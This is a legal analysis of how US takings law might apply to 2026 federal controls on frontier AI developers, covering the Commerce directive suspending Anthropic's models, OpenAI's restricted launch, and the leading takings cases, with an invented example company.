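# Regulatory takings and federal control of AI developers short of seizure

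## Federal control of AI developers and the law of takings

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, as when it takes a field to build a fort. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has also applied the clause to some laws and orders that leave the owner in possession, and lawyers call the result a regulatory taking. The doctrine developed mostly around land. It is now relevant to companies that develop frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, because in 2026 the federal government began to control what those companies may release and to whom, without seizing any of them.

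*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the US government's likely role in frontier AI, forecast roughly this kind of control. It predicted that the government would use one policy lever after another as security concerns grew, and would nationalise the developers outright only as a last resort. It also predicted that the line between regulation and nationalisation would blur. Courts applying takings law would still have to draw a line somewhere between the two, because the government owes compensation only for a taking.

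### Four kinds of control

Compelled access to computing power means an order that a developer let the government, or someone the government names, use its chips and data centres. No such order has come to light, so this control is hypothetical. The nearest thing to it is a threat described in Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned the AI developer Anthropic that the Pentagon might use the Act, which concerns production for national defence, to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. According to a later Lawfare analysis, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday and had turned to designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

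A deployment ban forbids a developer from offering a model. The government has imposed such a ban temporarily but never permanently. The Brennan Center (2026) described the Commerce Department's directive of June 12, 2026, as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The directive led Anthropic to withdraw that model and Claude Mythos 5 until July 1.

Limits on commercial use leave a model on the market but restrict who may buy it or for what purpose. The government has also used these informally. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, confirmed on June 26 that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of entities vetted by the federal government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two June episodes as proof that a supposedly voluntary testing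 programme was really compulsory preapproval. In August the administration reportedly finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier models and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put government-appointed representatives of a federal fund on the boards of large AI companies, where they would vote on company decisions. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

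No court appears to have ruled on a takings claim by a frontier developer against any of the four federal controls. The closest litigation is a suit against a state over a disclosure law, which Musser (2026) describes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged a California law requiring developers to publish high-level facts about their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal court refused to temporarily block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. xAI appealed. Applying takings law to the four federal controls therefore requires inference from cases about other things, such as coal, rental property and pesticide data.

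### What the clause requires

The clause provides that private property shall not "be taken for public use, without just compensation". Each part of that phrase does separate work.

The Takings Clause protects property, which doesn't include everything of value to a business. A data centre is plainly property. Model weights, the numbers learned in training that together with the model's architecture make up a working model, are a harder case. But the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can qualify as property, and Musser points out that secrecy is often the only legal protection AI developers have for what they build. An expected sale may fall outside the clause even when the property it depends on is protected.

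*Taken* cannot have its everyday meaning, because the government would then owe compensation for collecting taxes. Merrill (2025), in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"*, collects the cases in which government takes property and by general agreement pays nothing: taxes, fines, the forfeiture of property used in a crime, and the destruction of a building to stop a fire. *Per Se Non-Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, adds national security activities to the grounds on which courts have refused compensation outright. A government lawyer defending a control over an AI developer would certainly invoke that ground, but it does not protect the government in every case. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court found a taking where the government had seized and operated a coal mine to prevent a national strike, although the government presumably considered the seizure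 urgent.

Scholars disagree most sharply over the words *public use*. Most commentators read them as limiting the purposes for which the government may take property. Merrill thinks they identify the takings that require payment, which are those where the government wants the property as a resource for a public project. If he is right, a developer has a strong claim when the government commandeers its chips for federal work, but a weaker one when the government keeps its model off the market as dangerous, since nobody is putting the model to use. The Supreme Court has proceeded differently, treating appropriations as takings and then recognising a long list of exceptions drawn from history and existing property law.

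*Just compensation* is money equal to the value of the property taken.

To explain why the Constitution requires payment, courts usually quote *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a dispute over unpaid suppliers to a naval shipbuilder. There, the Supreme Court wrote that the Takings Clause exists to stop government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should in fairness carry. The principle has obvious appeal to a developer that has lost a product for the sake of everyone's safety, but it doesn't decide cases, because nearly all regulation burdens some people more than others.

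### How regulation came under the clause

For most of the nineteenth century and into the twentieth, the Takings Clause covered only appropriations and physical invasions. That changed with *Pennsylvania Coal Company v. Mahon* (1922), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a single house in Pennsylvania coal country.

In 1878 the coal company sold the surface of a plot and kept the right to remove all the coal under it. The buyer accepted the risk and waived any claim for damage. In 1921 Pennsylvania passed the Kohler Act, which forbade mining anthracite in a way that caused a dwelling to subside. The Mahons, who held the house under that deed, relied on the act to stop the company from digging beneath them, and the state's highest court sided with them.

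Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, reversed. Holmes conceded that government could hardly function if it had to pay for every fall in property values caused by a change in the law. But he said this principle had limits, and one factor in setting them was how much value the owner had lost. He reasoned that the right to coal is valuable because the owner can mine it at a profit, so a law that makes mining commercially impracticable has nearly the same effect as taking the coal away. He therefore held that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking". Holmes added that a strong public desire for improvement does not justify "a shorter cut than the constitutional way of paying for the change".

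An AI model that nobody may sell closely resembles the coal that nobody could mine in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon*, but the analogy is weak on the public interest. Holmes thought the interest behind the Kohler Act was slight, at least as it applied to the Mahons. The case involved one private house, whose occupants could protect themselves if the company gave notice, and whose title came from a buyer who had agreed to take the risk. An order against a model that could help strangers attack a power grid would protect people who had not accepted the risk and could not avoid it by moving out.

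Justice Louis Brandeis dissented in *Mahon* on two grounds, both of which would matter to an AI developer. First, he argued that the state had taken nothing, because it had prohibited a harmful use, left the owner in possession and made no use of the coal itself. If mining released poisonous gas, he reasoned, no one would doubt that the state could forbid it without buying the coalfield. Second, he disagreed with how Holmes measured the loss. Holmes considered only the coal that had to stay in the ground, all of which the company had lost. Brandeis wanted to compare that coal's value with the value of the whole property, in which case the loss might be negligible. The decision did not settle which property to measure the loss against, and a developer with one banned model and several permitted ones would face the same argument.

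### How *Lingle* sorts the tests

Holmes gave no way to tell when a regulation goes too far. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* describes 1922 to 1978 as a period when the Court had announced the idea of a regulatory taking but offered few criteria for finding one. The Court then developed many criteria, which its unanimous opinion in *Lingle v. Chevron U. S. A. Inc.* (2005) lays out most clearly.

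Hawaii had capped the rent that oil companies could charge dealers who leased their petrol stations. Chevron argued that the cap was a taking because it would not lower prices for drivers. It won in the lower courts by relying on an earlier case, which had said almost in passing that a regulation takes property if it does not "substantially advance" a legitimate public interest. Chevron had not shown much of a loss. The parties agreed that the law would cut its rent by about $207,000 a year at 11 stations but let it collect more at the other 53, so its total rent could rise by nearly $1.1 million.

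The Court threw the formula out. Whether a law works, it reasoned, tells a judge nothing about how heavily the law burdens an owner. An effective law may ruin someone and a foolish one may cost almost nothing. What the genuine tests have in common is that each looks for measures "functionally equivalent" to the classic taking, in which government appropriates property or ousts the owner. There are three of them:

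- **Physical taking.** If the government appropriates, occupies or enters property, or lets others do so, it normally owes compensation however small the loss.
- **Total-loss rule.** Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property law already barred that use.
- **Three-factor test.** Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which governs most other cases, a court weighs the economic impact on the owner, the interference with investment-backed expectations and the character of the government action.

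A physical entry resembles a seizure because it destroys the owner's right to keep others out. A total loss of use resembles one because it leaves the owner in much the same position as if the property had been seized. The three-factor test covers other regulations whose effects are close enough to those of a seizure. By that measure, compelled use of a data centre is much closer to a seizure than a rule about which customers may buy a model. *Lingle* also mentions a separate doctrine for exactions, property the government demands as a condition of granting a permit.

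The choice of test can strongly affect the outcome. The first two tests are per se rules, under which one fact establishes the taking without balancing. *Per Se Non-Takings* reports the common view among commentators that owners tend to win under such rules, while the government does much better under *Penn Central*. The same article finds that the present Court increasingly favors per se rules. A developer's lawyers will therefore try to describe almost any control as an entry or a total loss, and some of those descriptions will be strained.

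Under *Lingle*, a developer also cannot base a takings claim on the argument that a ban on its model makes nobody safer, perhaps because a foreign rival sells something just as capable. That argument could instead support a challenge to the order as arbitrary or beyond the agency's powers.

### Why the usual remedy is money

The clause allows the government to take property if it pays. In words that *Lingle* quotes from a 1987 case, it "places a condition on the exercise of that power". When the federal government takes property, the owner can normally sue for payment afterwards. Most such suits go to the Court of Federal Claims, a trial court in Washington whose decisions do not bind other courts. Appeals go to the Federal Circuit, whose precedents bind the trial court. Because owners can sue for payment, a takings claim will not ordinarily win an order stopping the federal measure.

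Musser describes a case in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts statute on tobacco ingredients because it took companies' trade secrets and offered them no means of compensation. Because the case concerned a state law, it is probably not a good model for a developer trying to block a federal directive.

If the federal measure is itself unlawful, the developer needs to sue to have the order set aside rather than seek compensation. Under *Lingle*, no amount of compensation can authorise an action that serves no public use or is so arbitrary that it violates due process. The choice of suit matters in practice because a compensation claim can run for years while the control stays in force.

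### The order of questions

A lawyer or judge would take the questions in roughly this order.

1. Did the government compel the act, and had it authorised the officials who did so?
2. What property did the measure reach?
3. Was there a physical taking?
4. Against what whole should the court measure the loss?
5. Was the loss total?
6. If not, what does the three-factor test say?
7. Was the control a condition of a permit?

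The most common mistake is to skip the earlier questions and start with the size of the loss. A developer that gave up $50 billion in sales at an official's request may have no claim, because it may have acted voluntarily. The third question does not depend on the amount, so a developer that had to surrender even a single rack of servers may have a good claim. The fourth question has to come before the fifth, because no one can tell whether a loss is total without first defining the property it is measured against.

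The seventh question differs somewhat from the others. A demand that would be a taking if the government imposed it outright may be permissible as a condition of a permit that the government could have refused, provided the demand is connected to the reason for refusing and proportionate to it. In the cases behind that rule, authorities told landowners who wanted to build that they had to open part of their land to the public. If frontier models now need federal approval in practice, as critics of the 2026 framework maintain, many controls on developers may take the form of permit conditions, and this question could come up much earlier than its place on the list suggests.

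### An example company

The tests depend heavily on proportions, which are easier to follow with numbers. The company below and all its figures are invented. Values are as of the day before any federal control takes effect.

| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Whole company | $400 billion |
| Newest model | $160 billion |
| Older models | $140 billion |
| Everything else | $100 billion |
| AI chips owned | 500,000 |
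| Time a model sells before a successor replaces it | about 12 months |

"Everything else" includes the chips and data centres. Only the last row has no real counterpart in the land cases. The owner of a beachfront plot under a two-year building freeze can still build when the freeze ends. But after a year-long ban on its newest model, the example company gets back a product that customers would have been leaving by then even without the ban.

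## Checking that the government compelled and authorised the act

A takings claim fails early if the owner gave the property up voluntarily, or if the official who took it had no power to commit the government. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic is so far the only federal order against a frontier developer on which to test both points. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later is a useful contrast because it followed a request.

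### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, but only partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

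Commerce's letter did not explain its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a more alarming account, summarised by Rozenshtein. He said a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and Anthropic refused.

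No court appears to have tested either account. Which one is right hardly matters to the question of compulsion, because both end with an order.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On June 26, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates the end of the whole directive to June 30, 18 days after it began. Access returned from July 1.

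### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

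Bloomberg published the text on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal grounds that Commerce cited. The first was a regulation about exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is an odd basis for an order that also shut out Canadians. The second was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

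Both grounds apply only if an export took place. Sending model weights abroad would presumably count as one. The "deemed export" rule also covers releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. But someone using Fable 5 receives only answers to prompts, not its weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release of it. According to Mayer Brown, three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export control, which suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover it.

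Commerce could reply that access may eventually give away much of what a model can do, because a foreign laboratory can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop, for example, equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker reason for blocking all of them, and Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce aimed its letter at the models rather than at particular outputs.

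The critics' argument seems stronger, but no court is known to have decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later.

### Orders, requests and pressure

The directive was compulsory, whether or not it was legal. Anthropic objected publicly and complied because it had to, so its compliance was not voluntary.

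Complying with a government request is usually voluntary. In *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992), a challenge to rent control at mobile-home parks, the Supreme Court wrote that a physical taking occurs only where the government "requires the landowner to submit" to an occupation. The park owners lost because they had chosen to rent out their land. Sacks says officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. By the same logic, if Anthropic had agreed then, its claim would have been much weaker than it was after it refused and received a letter. A developer that wants to preserve its claim therefore has a reason to insist on a written order.

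Officials can also apply pressure without giving an order. The leading case on such pressure is the Federal Circuit's *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States* (2014), which arose from the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler. In 2009 both carmakers depended on federal loans. The government rejected their first recovery plans and told them they had too many dealers. According to the dealers, it also made further money conditional on cutting dealerships. The carmakers then used bankruptcy to end franchises that state and federal law would otherwise have protected. The dealers sued the United States, although the carmakers had formally made the decision.

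The court first asked whether the harm to the dealers was direct and intended or a side effect. If the government requisitions a steelmaker's whole output, for example, a customer's loss of a supply contract is only a side effect. If the harm is intended, the government may be liable if the company that inflicted it was acting as the government's agent, or if the government's influence was "coercive rather than merely persuasive".

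Earlier cases give some idea of what counts as coercion. After the Second World War, the United States discovered that it had sold military equipment in the Philippines by mistake, and it asked the Philippine government to ban its export. American forces had just liberated the country, and Washington had given it $100 million worth of surplus property. A court decided that the request was coercive in those circumstances. By contrast, the Federal Circuit found that the United States had used only friendly persuasion to influence an expropriation by El Salvador. It also found no coercion when Congress offered states grants to outlaw cigarette sales to minors and California responded by banning vending machines from places open to minors. The court said that Congress had offered an incentive but California had chosen to act on it.

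For the carmakers, the Federal Circuit listed facts that would matter:

- whether the government insisted on the terminations
- whether they would have happened anyway
- whether the companies could have survived without the money
- whether the government had helped to create the crisis
- whether it had targeted the dealers

It added that proof of coercion would be necessary but not sufficient. The dealers eventually lost, both in the trial court and on appeal. The Federal Circuit's *Taylor & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (2020) recounts the trial court's findings that the government had not coerced Chrysler and that the dealers had not proved their franchises would have had any value without the government's actions.

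In *Dinh v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit applied the same test to Puerto Rico's debts. Congress had created an oversight board with power to take public bodies through a form of bankruptcy. The board used that power on a public body that had issued more than $17 billion in bonds, and holders of its junior bonds recovered about 56%. They argued that the United States was liable because a federal statute had authorised the board to act. The court rejected this argument because the board had "sole discretion" over whether to restructure, so Congress had not coerced it, and the bondholders conceded that it was not a federal agent. In January 2026, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Dinh v. United States*, the Supreme Court declined to hear their argument for dropping the coercion requirement.

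*Dinh* also explains when an owner need not prove that the government coerced a third party. If the government orders an owner to admit someone, such as a cable company or union organisers, it directly takes the owner's right to exclude. If officials ordered the example company to open its data centres to a defence contractor, the company would not have to show that they had coerced the contractor. If they instead pressured a cloud provider to cut the company off, the company would have to prove that they coerced the provider or used it as their agent.

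### The request to OpenAI

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, invited developers to work with the government before releasing frontier models. The Center for American Progress quotes the order as stating that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, saying the government had requested it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

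The court's list in *A & D* is a good guide to whether pressure amounts to coercion, although the case does not fit these facts exactly, because the government was asking OpenAI directly, not through a third party, to hold back its own product. Some of the list favours OpenAI. Altman's message is evidence that OpenAI would not have limited the launch without the request, which concerned a single company's models. The government also more plainly caused OpenAI's difficulty, since Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, whereas the carmakers needed help because of a recession.

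The public record contains no threat addressed to OpenAI, however, and the company defended the limited launch as its own strategy, calling it "the strongest path to broader availability" in a passage that Mayer Brown quotes. This suggests that OpenAI cooperated because it expected to do better that way, which is persuasion rather than compulsion. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, argues that the Anthropic directive was an implicit threat to every other developer. Developers may well have understood it that way, but a court would still want evidence that officials used the threat to get this particular concession. Without that evidence, OpenAI would probably lose on compulsion. An email from an official offering OpenAI a choice between a limited launch and a letter like Anthropic's would make its case considerably stronger.

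The unpublished August framework raises the same problem. A developer that submits a model for testing counts as having volunteered unless it can show what it would have lost by refusing, which is harder while the terms remain secret.

### Whether the global shutdown was Anthropic's choice

Commerce barred foreign nationals from the two models. Its directive did not order a general public shutdown, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes. A government lawyer could concede that Commerce compelled the loss of foreign users but still argue that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans.

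A lot of money could depend on this. Suppose the example company received a permanent order in the same terms against its newest model, which is worth $160 billion, and foreign users accounted for 40% of that value. On its face, the order would reach only that 40%, or $64 billion. The other $96 billion would count only if the company could show that the order left it no practical way to keep serving Americans.

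Anthropic's position is convincing for the first days of the June directive. The order applied at once to a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to establish which users were citizens or lawful permanent residents, and it said it could not do so on short notice. The argument would weaken with time. Within a month or two, a company might be able to verify the staff of some large American customers, and if it never tried, a court could reasonably call the rest of the shutdown a business decision. A developer in this position should record which partial measures it considered and why each would have failed.

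### Authorisation

An official cannot commit the government to pay for property just by taking it. Congress controls federal spending, so courts require that the act be authorised. Authorisation is harder to judge when an official acts under a statute but goes further than it allows.

In September 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped landlords across the country from evicting tenants for not paying rent, though the tenants still owed it. Congress extended the order for a month and the CDC then renewed it several times. In August 2021 the Supreme Court allowed a lower court's decision against the order to take effect, because the challengers were "virtually certain to succeed" in showing that the CDC had exceeded its powers.

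Another group of landlords had meanwhile sued for compensation. The government, which had spent months defending the order as lawful, now argued that the order was unauthorised and therefore could not be a taking. The Court of Federal Claims agreed, but the Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

Judge Prost, writing for the majority, held that "authorised" has a special meaning in takings law, under which an unlawful act can still be "chargeable to the government". An act is usually chargeable if officials were acting within the normal scope of their duties, for example if they misread a statute but carried it out in good faith. It usually isn't if they went outside those duties, or did something that Congress had explicitly prohibited or otherwise clearly meant to prevent.

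Prost drew this distinction from older cases. When the Secretary of War took land for a dam, the government had to pay even for any part outside the survey that Congress had approved. But it owed nothing extra when an agency occupied a basement after Congress had fixed the full rent for the building. The CDC's order counted as authorised because stopping the spread of disease between states was the agency's job, several judges had agreed with its reading of the statute, and Congress itself had extended the order. Prost observed that, on the government's theory, officials could occupy property for months, resist every attempt to remove them and then refuse to pay because they should never have been there.

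Judge Dyk argued in dissent that officials who exceed the statute that gives them their power act without authority, so an owner can ask a court to stop them but cannot claim compensation. On this view, an act might still be authorised if it broke some other statute or rested on a mistake of fact. Dyk cited more than a century of Supreme Court decisions and warned of the cost, since Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental assistance to deal with the moratorium's effects. Dyk also pointed out that these landlords had never sought an injunction. That criticism is fair where an order lasts almost a year, but it has less force for one like the June directive, which ended a week after the first known lawsuit.

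The Supreme Court has not resolved this disagreement. When the Federal Circuit refused to rehear *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025) in June 2025, Judge Chen agreed with the refusal but wrote that "authorized" has two reasonable meanings and that the Supreme Court should choose between them. In the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), the government asked for until November 3, 2025, to seek review, and the Court agreed. Poist (2025), in *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, reports that the deadline passed without a petition. Poist, writing for a landlords' association, describes the remaining work as calculating damages, but the appeal established only that the landlords had a valid claim to pursue, and they still had to prove it.

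Under the majority's test, the June directive was probably authorised. BIS's job is to administer export controls, and it often issues "is informed" letters. Nobody seems to have identified a statute that forbids it to control remote access. The pending Remote Access Security Act does not amount to a prohibition, although Congress's outright rejection of such a bill might. In one case the *Darby* judges discussed, a court denied compensation over a military base expansion because Congress had twice rejected the expansion. The case for authorisation is weaker than it was for the CDC's order, since Congress extended that order but never extended the directive. If the Supreme Court adopted Dyk's rule, authorisation would depend on whether remote use is an export. If it is not, Commerce exceeded its statute and would owe nothing for a taking.

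OpenAI would have trouble here too, because it is not obvious which statute officials were carrying out when they asked for a limited launch. It also tends to be harder to prove that informal pressure amounted to compulsion, and harder to attribute that pressure to Congress.

### Arguing in two courts

A developer may want a district court to set aside an order against it and the Court of Federal Claims to award money for the time the order was in force. It would then argue in the first court that the agency exceeded its power and in the second that the agency's act was authorised.

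Under *Darby*, those positions are compatible only if the developer chooses its grounds for challenging the order carefully. It can safely argue that Commerce misunderstood the word "release". But if it argues that Congress had forbidden the order, or that no official could honestly have believed it lawful, it is describing an unauthorised act, and the government will cite those arguments against it in the compensation case.

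Allegations of retaliation are especially awkward. Just Security mentions speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Proof of that might greatly help to get an order struck down. But the majority in *Darby* relied heavily on the CDC's good faith, so a company that had proved bad faith would struggle to use the same reasoning.

The developer also has to plan the order in which it files its suits. Under section 1500 of the federal judicial code, the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear an owner's claim if, at the time of filing, the owner already has a suit pending elsewhere over substantially the same facts. The *Darby* landlords could rely on a victory that other owners had already won, and a developer might similarly benefit if a customer such as Legion LegalTech brought the challenge.

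Uncertainty about compensation can at least help a company seeking an injunction in the first court. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, the steel companies sought an injunction. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court decided the legality of the seizure immediately, partly because its earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover for property that officials had taken unlawfully.

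### When illegal exaction fits better

In an illegal exaction claim, the owner asks for the return of money that the government obtained, directly or in effect, contrary to law. The illegality of the act is part of the claim, so the owner can argue in both courts that the act was illegal. The landlords in *Darby* pleaded illegal exaction as an alternative to a taking. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed that claim too, and the Federal Circuit did not rule on it because the landlords had said it did not need to if their takings claim survived.

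An illegal exaction claim is of little use against a bare prohibition. Anthropic may have lost a great deal of business in June 2026, but the government did not receive that money. The claim would suit a developer that had to pay for permission. If Commerce refused to let the example company release its newest model until it paid $500 million, and no statute allowed the charge, the company could sue to get the money back without proving a taking. It could not use the claim to recover sales it lost while deciding whether to pay.

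## Identifying the property and separating it from lost business

A developer that can show the order was authorised must still identify the property it took. Under the Federal Circuit's two-part test, explained in *Huntleigh USA Corporation v. United States* (2008), the court decides first whether the claimant had a property interest at the time of the alleged taking, and then whether the government took that interest. Developers will usually pass the first part but may well fail the second, because much of what a federal control destroys is business that depends on property rather than the property itself.

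### What a developer or its investors might claim

Chips and buildings are easy to identify as property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over raisins, the Supreme Court confirmed that the government must pay when it appropriates movable goods, just as it must for land.

A developer would claim its model weights as a trade secret. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) because state law did. A company loses this claim if it publishes its weights, but it can sell a model's answers and keep the claim if the weights stay secret on its own servers. Secret weights probably qualify as trade secrets, but no court appears to have said so in a takings case.

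The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether the Takings Clause protects patents. In June 2026 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims held that it does, in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States* (2026), a case about banned rifle attachments called bump stocks. The government had argued that a patent is merely a "public franchise". The Supreme Court used that phrase in a 2018 decision, but warned against reading the decision to mean that patents fall outside the clause. The Court of Federal Claims also let claims over a copyright and a trademark go ahead, with almost no separate discussion of either. Copyright clearly covers code that people write, but it is doubtful that it covers model weights, because a training process sets those numbers rather than a person.

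Contracts with customers are property too, although their owners lose most of the cases below.

Investors own shares in the company, which itself owns the chips and weights. An investor who complains only that a ban lowered the share price will usually have to leave the claim to the company. An order that changed shareholders' own rights, such as the right to elect directors, would raise a separate question.

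The freedom to run the business is the weakest candidate for property. In *College Savings Bank v. Florida Prepaid* (1999), a due process case, the Supreme Court held that a business's assets are property but the activity of doing business or making a profit is not. Goodwill counts as an asset, and so does going-concern value, the likelihood that existing customers will keep coming back. The rest of *Huntleigh* shows that owning those assets does little to help a company's takings claim.

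### Steel that went to the government

In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company at well below the market price. Before the first delivery, the government requisitioned all the plate Allegheny would make in 1918. It told Allegheny not to perform Omnia's contract and threatened to take over the whole plant if the company tried. Omnia put its loss at $990,000.

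In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property and that the government would have to pay for it if it had been taken. But the Court held that the government had taken only the steel. If Allegheny had refused to deliver, the government would have enforced the requisition statute, not Omnia's contract, and Allegheny would have claimed just compensation, not the contract price, if the government had refused to pay. The contract was therefore "not appropriated but ended". The Court was also worried that, because the government had taken over railways, shipyards and factories during the war, Omnia's theory would have made it owe money on an "appalling number" of other people's contracts.

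Omnia had a good answer to this. Its backers had sold Allegheny the land and machinery for a steel mill, and had taken most of the price as a right to buy plate cheaply. Omnia's letters of credit had then helped Allegheny buy the raw material. Omnia's lawyers argued that the government used that capacity and material to make the plates Omnia had ordered, so it received everything Omnia had paid for.

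The U.S. Supreme Court accepted something close to this argument a year later, in *Brooks-Scanlon Corporation v. United States* (1924). The government had requisitioned an unfinished ship, and with it the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and inspections. The Court held that this put the government in the buyer's place and took the contract. It is hard to see why Omnia deserved less than the ship's buyer. Still, lawyers can use the two decisions to ask whether the government ended a contract or took over its benefits.

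### A warehouse full of car parts

In 1942 the government condemned 93,000 square feet of a Chicago warehouse for about a year. General Motors leased the warehouse to store car parts and had to clear the space in days. A jury awarded the company $38,597.86, roughly the rent for the bare floor space. General Motors had offered to prove that moving out cost more than $46,000 and that it lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, but the trial judge refused to hear the evidence.

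The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1945), described property as a group of rights in a thing, such as the rights to possess, use and dispose of it. The Takings Clause protects those rights but not "other collateral interests which may be incident to his ownership". When the government buys an owner out entirely, it does not pay for future profits, moving costs or the goodwill attached to the location. General Motors could recover more because the government had taken only part of its lease. The company could use its moving costs as evidence of what a temporary tenant would have paid for the space, and the government owed it separate compensation for the fixtures, but not for harm to the business.

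The Court itself raised the best objection, which is that any owner would consider lost profits and moving costs before agreeing to a price, so an owner who receives only market value ends up worse off. It admitted that the consequences "often are harsh" but said any remedy was up to Congress.

The dispute in General Motors's case was over how much the government owed, not whether it had taken something. Later courts also use the phrase "collateral interests" to decide whether there was a taking, and the Court of Federal Claims criticised the government in *Modern Sportsman* for confusing the two uses. The court described consequential damages as the uncompensated losses that follow a taking, whereas a claimant has lost only a collateral interest if the government never acted on its protected property. For a developer, treating a loss as consequential damages reduces the award, but a finding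 that it lost only a collateral interest ends the case.

### Rifles without a permit

The Federal Circuit's *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993) is the leading example of a claim that ended this way. Mitchell Arms held federal permits to import rifles from Yugoslavia, and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms revoked them. The company still owned its rifles but had lost the chance to bring them into the United States and sell them there. The court held that this chance was a collateral interest because it came from the permits, not from owning the rifles. The Federal Circuit later rejected a similar claim after an embargo on Chinese weapons. Small Arms Review, a trade magazine, reports that the court found nothing in the law to suggest that permission to import becomes irrevocable once granted.

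The objection to *Mitchell Arms* is that *General Motors* lists the right to dispose of a thing among the rights that make up property, and a dealer who cannot sell in the market it bought for has lost most of that right's value. The reasoning also lets the government shrink property over time by first requiring a permit for some use and later revoking the permit. The result is easier to defend on its facts, since anyone importing rifles knows that the government controls the border.

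### Airport screening

By November 2001 Huntleigh USA was screening passengers and baggage at about 35 airports under contracts with about 75 airlines. No major airline had dropped it since 1991. After the September 11 attacks, Congress gave all airport screening to a new federal agency. The statute let the government take over the existing contracts if it paid adequate compensation. Instead of taking over the contracts, the government did the work itself, which destroyed the market for private screening.

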